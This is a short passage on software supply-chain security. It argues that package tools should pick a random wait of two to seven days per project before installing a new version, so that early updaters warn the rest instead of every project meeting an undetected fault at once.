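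Shared waiting periods are easier to fix. If a million projects all wait exactly three days to install a new version, any fault that the scanners missed reaches all of them at once. A tool could instead choose a random wait of two to seven days for each project. This would have almost no downside for ordinary versions, and the first projects to update would give the others a few days' warning.
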